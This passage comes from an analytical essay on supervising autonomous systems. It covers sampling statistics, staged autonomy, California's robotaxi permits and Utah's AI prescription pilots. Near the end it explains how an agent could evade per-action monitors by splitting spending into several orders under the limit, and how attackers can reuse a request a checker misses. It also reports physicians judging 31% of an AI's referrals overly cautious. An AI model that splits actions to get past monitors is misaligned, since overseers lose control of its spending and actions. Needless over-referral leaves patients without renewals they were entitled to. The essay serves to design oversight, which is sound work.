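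The agent takes about ten harmful actions a day, and the reviewer sees one every two days on average. Unless the company holds actions back until they are reviewed, the harm has already happened by the time the reviewer sees it. Sampling is much better at showing that a problem exists than at stopping individual harmful actions. Over five days, a reviewer who recognises every harmful action in the sample has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one, though the agent has taken about 50 by the end of that period.

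A reviewer who finds nothing has still learned something. If the true rate of harmful actions is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent actions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, we set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean sample of size *n* would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

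| Independent trials with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 500 | About 0.6% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in a million |

A clean sample of 500 actions is therefore compatible with up to 60 harmful actions a day among the agent's 10,000. If the reviewer recognises only 60 per cent of harmful actions, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*, or 100 harmful actions a day. The rule also applies to overseers. One who catches all of 30 planted failures has shown only that their catch rate is at least about 90 per cent.

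The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If a test consists of 30 different commands, each repeated 100 times, and the checker nearly always gives the same answer to the same command, the 3,000 trials provide little more information than 30. The highest plausible failure rate is then about 10 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

Estimating a failure rate from tests also assumes that the system stays the same. Suppose a company runs 600 tests a month and replaces its model every month. Even if it never sees a failure, it can claim only that each version fails less than about 0.5 per cent of the time. It can't combine a year of results to claim a much lower rate unless it has good evidence that the versions behave alike. The company could run more tests on each version, but if developers keep adjusting the model to pass the same tests, the results will gradually become less useful for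 predicting how it handles new situations.

Adversaries cause a different problem because they don't choose their attacks at random. Suppose a checker fails on one request in 100,000. A random test of 3,000 requests has about a 3 per cent chance of including one that the checker fails on. An attacker who finds such a request can use it every time.

None of the 720 attacks that Trajectory Labs tried on Claude Code's auto mode succeeded. The rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4 per cent, but only if future attacks come from the same mix as those tested. An attacker who knows which attacks failed will try something else. For deliberate attacks, a better guarantee would describe the attackers the system has withstood, including how skilled they were, how much they knew about the checker and how long they had.

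### Turning vague rules into testable ones

Langer and colleagues expect compliance checks to range from simple checklists to experiments with real overseers. They suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. Experiments cost more and need people with research skills, and regulators would have to decide when a new model or a change of staff requires a new experiment. Regulators could save money by requiring experiments only where a missed error would do serious harm.

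The table rewrites some common requirements so that a test could show whether an organisation meets them. The third and fourth are based on Langer and colleagues' sample checklist. The numbers are examples, and a regulator would need to set the actual values according to the harm at stake and the time available to prevent it.

| Common wording | Testable wording |
|---|---|
| A trained person must monitor the system continuously. | Monitors stop at least 80% of unannounced test failures of the listed types, including in the last hour of a shift. |
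| A person must review every decision. | Reviewers reject at least 90% of planted errors and no more than 5% of sound decisions, at their normal workload. |
| Overseers must be aware that they may trust the system too much. | When the system gives a wrong answer, overseers find the error at least as often as they do without seeing that answer. |
| The system must have a stop button. | The button stops the machine at full speed, under full load, within two metres in every monthly test. |
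| The operator must maintain a reliable connection. | If the machine hears nothing for 1.5 seconds, it enters a stated safe state by itself. Inspectors cut the link without warning. |
| Staff must respond promptly to alarms. | Each alarm reaches a person on duty within five seconds. In 95% of drills, that person acts within one minute, including when many alarms arrive together. |
| The agent must stay within appropriate spending limits. | The bank blocks spending above €500 a day and €2,000 a month, and the agent cannot change either limit. |
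| The company must review a sample of the system's actions. | For each new version, reviewers check at least 3,000 randomly chosen actions before the company expands its use. The company reports every harmful action found and the reviewers' hit rate on planted ones. |

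## Granting autonomy in steps and withdrawing it on evidence

Once a company has measured how often its machine fails and how many failures its overseers catch, it can ask whether it still needs so much supervision. The harm that gets through depends on three quantities:

unstopped failures = number of actions × failure rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose reviewers check all 10,000 actions a company's AI agent takes each month. A year later the agent is much better, so the company cuts back review and uses the agent far more widely.

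| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per month | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| Unstopped failures per month | 20 | 450 |
| Risk per action | 0.2% | 0.045% |

The company could truthfully advertise that each action is now more than four times safer, even though more than 22 times as many failures get through.

### Risk per action or total harm

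A limit on risk per action makes sense when the machine replaces something people were already doing. If employees would have taken the same million actions and 0.1 per cent had failed, there would have been 1,000 failures, so the machine's 450 is an improvement. But if nobody would have taken those actions otherwise, all 450 failures are additional, and the benefits of the service have to justify them.

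A limit on total harm can discourage improvement. A robotaxi company that halved its crash rate and tripled its mileage would cause 50 per cent more crashes. If a limit on total crashes stopped it from growing, some of its customers would go back to driving themselves, possibly at greater risk.

For failures that society can't tolerate even occasionally, the total number matters more than the risk per action. If a system takes a million actions a day, each with a one in ten million chance of causing a disaster, it will cause one every ten days on average. A rule for these failures should limit the expected number across all uses, so the permitted risk per action has to fall as use grows.

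Neither figure is enough to judge whether the company was right to cut back its review. If reviewers still caught 80 per cent of the better agent's failures, 100 a month would get through instead of 450, so the cut accounts for the other 350. At one minute per action, reviewing everything would take about 16,700 hours a month, or 48 hours for each extra failure stopped. That would be well worth the time if a failure kills someone, but not if it misfiles an email. The actual time per failure stopped would probably be higher, because people tend to miss more failures when failures are rare.

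Granting autonomy in steps limits the harm while the failure rate is still uncertain. By the rule of three, *n* trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/*n*. A next stage of *N* actions could then produce about 3*N*/*n* failures if nobody catches them. That is three failures if the stage is as large as all the testing before it, and thirty if it is ten times as large.

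### What 50,000 miles can show

California's 2026 rules require a company to test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, and then for another 50,000 without one, before it can apply to deploy the vehicle commercially, according to the California DMV. Heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles at each stage. The California State Assembly adds that only 100,000 of each 500,000 miles must be driven in the state, and that the earlier rules did not require companies to work through the stages in this way.

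If a light vehicle completes 50,000 miles without a serious crash, the rule of three puts its highest plausible rate at about one serious crash every 16,700 miles, a distance the average American motorist drives in about 15 months. So 50,000 clean miles can't rule out a crash rate that nobody would consider safe in a human driver.

The distance is much better at exposing common faults.

| The fault appears, on average, once every | Chance of seeing it within 50,000 miles |
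|---|---|
| 5,000 miles | Over 99.9% |
| 50,000 miles | 63% |
| 500,000 miles | 10% |
| 100 million miles | 0.05% |

The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A testing threshold could not be set that high, because a company would have to drive for years before it could carry a passenger.

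Crash-free miles with a safety driver are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they reflect the car and the driver together. To predict how the car will perform without the driver, the regulator needs to know how often the driver had to correct it, but the new reports omit some of those corrections.

The threshold is therefore a reasonable screen for cars that get stuck or brake for shadows, but it provides almost no evidence about deaths. That evidence comes mainly after approval. Waymo, which the California State Assembly describes as the only company with a deployment permit in the state, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, over 1,200 times the light-vehicle threshold.

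A company that completes the required miles can still be refused a permit. According to the law firm Covington, the DMV must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death before it approves deployment, but the regulations don't define the phrase. So neither companies nor the public can tell in advance what crash rate would be too high.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod inquiry

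Because mileage can't establish whether a vehicle is safe, California also requires a safety case covering at least 14 areas. This goes well beyond the federal system, in which companies can choose to publish a self-assessment that the national regulator does not approve or comment on. According to Covington, the California DMV will evaluate each safety case and can hire outside experts to help.

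The California DMV receives a "comprehensive description" of the safety case, which must explain how the company's evidence supports its claims, but the company doesn't have to hand over all the evidence. In its reasons, the DMV says the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. It also says no single safety standard covers automated driving, so instead of prescribing one, it wants companies to explain which standards and methods they used.

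The department also dropped a proposed duty to report material changes to the safety case within ten days. This fits badly with its view that companies must keep refining a safety case throughout the life of the system. Companies still need a permit modification for any of seven kinds of change, such as a different level of automation or different days of operation. But if a company discovers that a braking test in its safety case used the wrong tyres, part of the argument for its permit no longer holds, yet it may not need a modification because it has not changed the service.

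Critics of safety cases say that they turn into paperwork, and the standard example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most likely touched a very hot pipe. This danger had been part of the aircraft's design for decades, and the safety case that BAE Systems completed the year before the accident should have found it.

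Haddon-Cave called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a thirty-year record must be safe, so they documented a conclusion they had already reached. BAE handed the work over with about 40 per cent of the hazards still open and another 30 per cent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The inquiry found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

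A regulator that saw only a description of such a safety case would have had little chance of finding the gaps, because they were in the details. But the Nimrod's reviewers could have had every document and still didn't read them, so a regulator that demanded millions of pages might do no better. The DMV could take the description, pick a few claims at random, and ask for all the evidence behind them. Because a company would not know which claims the DMV would pick, it would have to keep all of its evidence in order.

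Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, focus them on the main dangers and rename them "risk cases" to remind authors to look for what could go wrong.

### Taking autonomy back

Under the 2018 rules the California DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. In August 2023 Cruise's robotaxis blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine, all within days of winning approval to expand. The department did not want to shut the service down, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. After claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by stopping the video too early, the department withdrew Cruise's driverless permit, which the company never got back.

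According to the California State Assembly, the department had acted against only two companies since it authorised self-driving cars. A regulator whose mildest penalty closes a business will tend to wait for a disaster before using it. The new rules provide intermediate measures, each of which affects a different part of the regulator's decision about whether to act.

| Restriction | Effect |
|---|---|
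| Fewer vehicles or shorter hours | Fewer actions |
| No driving in certain places, on certain roads or in certain weather | Probably a lower failure rate |
| A test driver or support staff back in the car | A higher catch rate |
| Suspension | No driving until the department lifts it |

A smaller fleet is the easiest restriction to impose and check, but it doesn't make any remaining car safer. Cruise had already agreed to halve its fleet when its car dragged the pedestrian. If the fault occurs mainly in heavy rain, keeping the cars off wet roads might prevent most of the harm and leave most of the service running. Restoring the driver is better when nobody yet understands the fault, because a person might catch failures the engineers haven't identified. This is only possible in cars with manual controls.

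To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has fixed the problem. The department may impose one if it finds an unreasonable risk, or if a company ignores a request for information, but the rules don't set a crash rate or number of blocked ambulances that would trigger a restriction. A published trigger would give the company a target to stay below and make it harder for the department to put off an unpopular decision. The trigger would need some flexibility, since a single crash can reveal a dangerous fault long before it shows up in the statistics.

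### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system made by the company Doctronic renew prescriptions under a contract that suspends some of the state's licensing rules. The system checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug or renew a controlled one. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how physician review decreases.

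| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes stage two as a 10 per cent sample. State officials can amend the plan in writing, so it may have changed since the two sides signed it.

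The contract lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum scores. Under the contract as written, the system moves to the next stage after a set number of patients, as California's cars do after a set number of miles. Even if physicians find no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as 1.2 per cent, and stage two could then contain 12 dangerous renewals.

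The pilot was still in stage one in August. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. For the other 9 per cent, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. The first or second physician approved 97 per cent of the recommendations. Physicians considered 31 per cent of the AI's referrals to a doctor overly cautious.

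At those rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of these, and about 22 would get neither physician's approval. Those 22 would not necessarily be dangerous. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents, and that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits either.

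The 97 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send some of the approved renewals to a second physician, without revealing the first one's answer. In addition, the physicians worked with Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review.

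Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had been too cautious about. This would spare patients unnecessary referrals to a doctor, but the system could also approve some cases that a doctor would have stopped. If the company makes that change, the results from the first five months will come from a system that patients no longer use.

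The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called on the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That was a good answer for stage one, but it will no longer apply when stage two begins. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the program, and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

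By stage three, the review would mostly measure errors instead of preventing them. If 1 per cent of renewals were unsafe and a physician read 50 in a month, the sample would have about a 60 per cent chance of containing no unsafe renewals. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, a stronger power than California had over Cruise, but officials can use it sensibly only if they notice that something has gone wrong. Pharmacists provide another safeguard, because the renewals are labelled as AI-generated and a pharmacist can refer any of them to a physician.

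Utah's later pilots have stricter conditions. Nolla Health's app, which began prescribing acne creams and gels in October, can move to the next stage only if its prescriptions match the physicians' judgement at least 95 per cent of the time. It must also catch every "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not receive the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Physicians review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, and then check at least 10 per cent each month. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) adds that a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews.

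These conditions are an improvement because a bad result can now stop the company from advancing, but the samples are still small. If ten of the first 100 patients have a hard stop and the app catches all ten, this shows only that it catches at least about 74 per cent of hard stops. That may be enough for acne cream, because the likely side effects are redness and peeling. Doctronic needs a pass mark more than Nolla does, because its list includes blood thinners, where a missed interaction could kill.

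### AI developers as their own regulators

California and Utah can withdraw permissions they granted, but developers of the most capable AI models have mostly decided for themselves when to stop and go on. In 2026, for example, OpenAI paused a model built for long tasks and later brought it back with monitoring that examines sequences of actions as well as single ones.

The change addresses a weakness in checking actions one by one. Suppose an agent may spend up to €100 without approval and places ten orders of €90 with the same supplier. Each order passes the check, but together they cost €900. A monitor that tracks the whole sequence could stop the agent at the second or third order.

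Such a monitor is harder to test than one that judges single actions. A long task may take an agent a day, so 300 independent trials would take 300 agent-days. Even if the monitor caught every planted failure, the company would know only that it misses no more than about 1 per cent. OpenAI judged for itself when the model was ready to return. To rely on that judgement, an outsider would need to know the monitor's catch rate and what result would lead the company to pause the model again.

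OpenAI has also called for developers to present a safety case before training continues. This checkpoint comes earlier than California's, which makes sense for AI agents because they can take real actions during training. The safety case is also harder to make at this stage, since the developer must predict how further training will change the model's abilities. The proposal would be strongest if someone outside the company could reject the safety case and training then had to stop, because a developer judging its own case has a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to approve it.

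Illinois will introduce audits of AI developers in 2028. An auditor has less reason than the developer to overlook a problem, but would have to repeat some of the tests or plant failures to learn whether the developer's safety plan works. An audit also can't stop a dangerous model unless a bad result obliges someone to act.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 relies on the companies' internal controls and on outside auditors. It is voluntary, so a company that fails its audit faces embarrassment and perhaps government pressure, but no legal penalty. Embarrassment can be effective when customers can see the failure and switch to a competitor, but it works less well if the auditor reports only to the company or if every competitor has the same problem. The companies could make the accord much stronger without a new law by publishing, before each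 audit, what result would make them withdraw a model and how long that would take.
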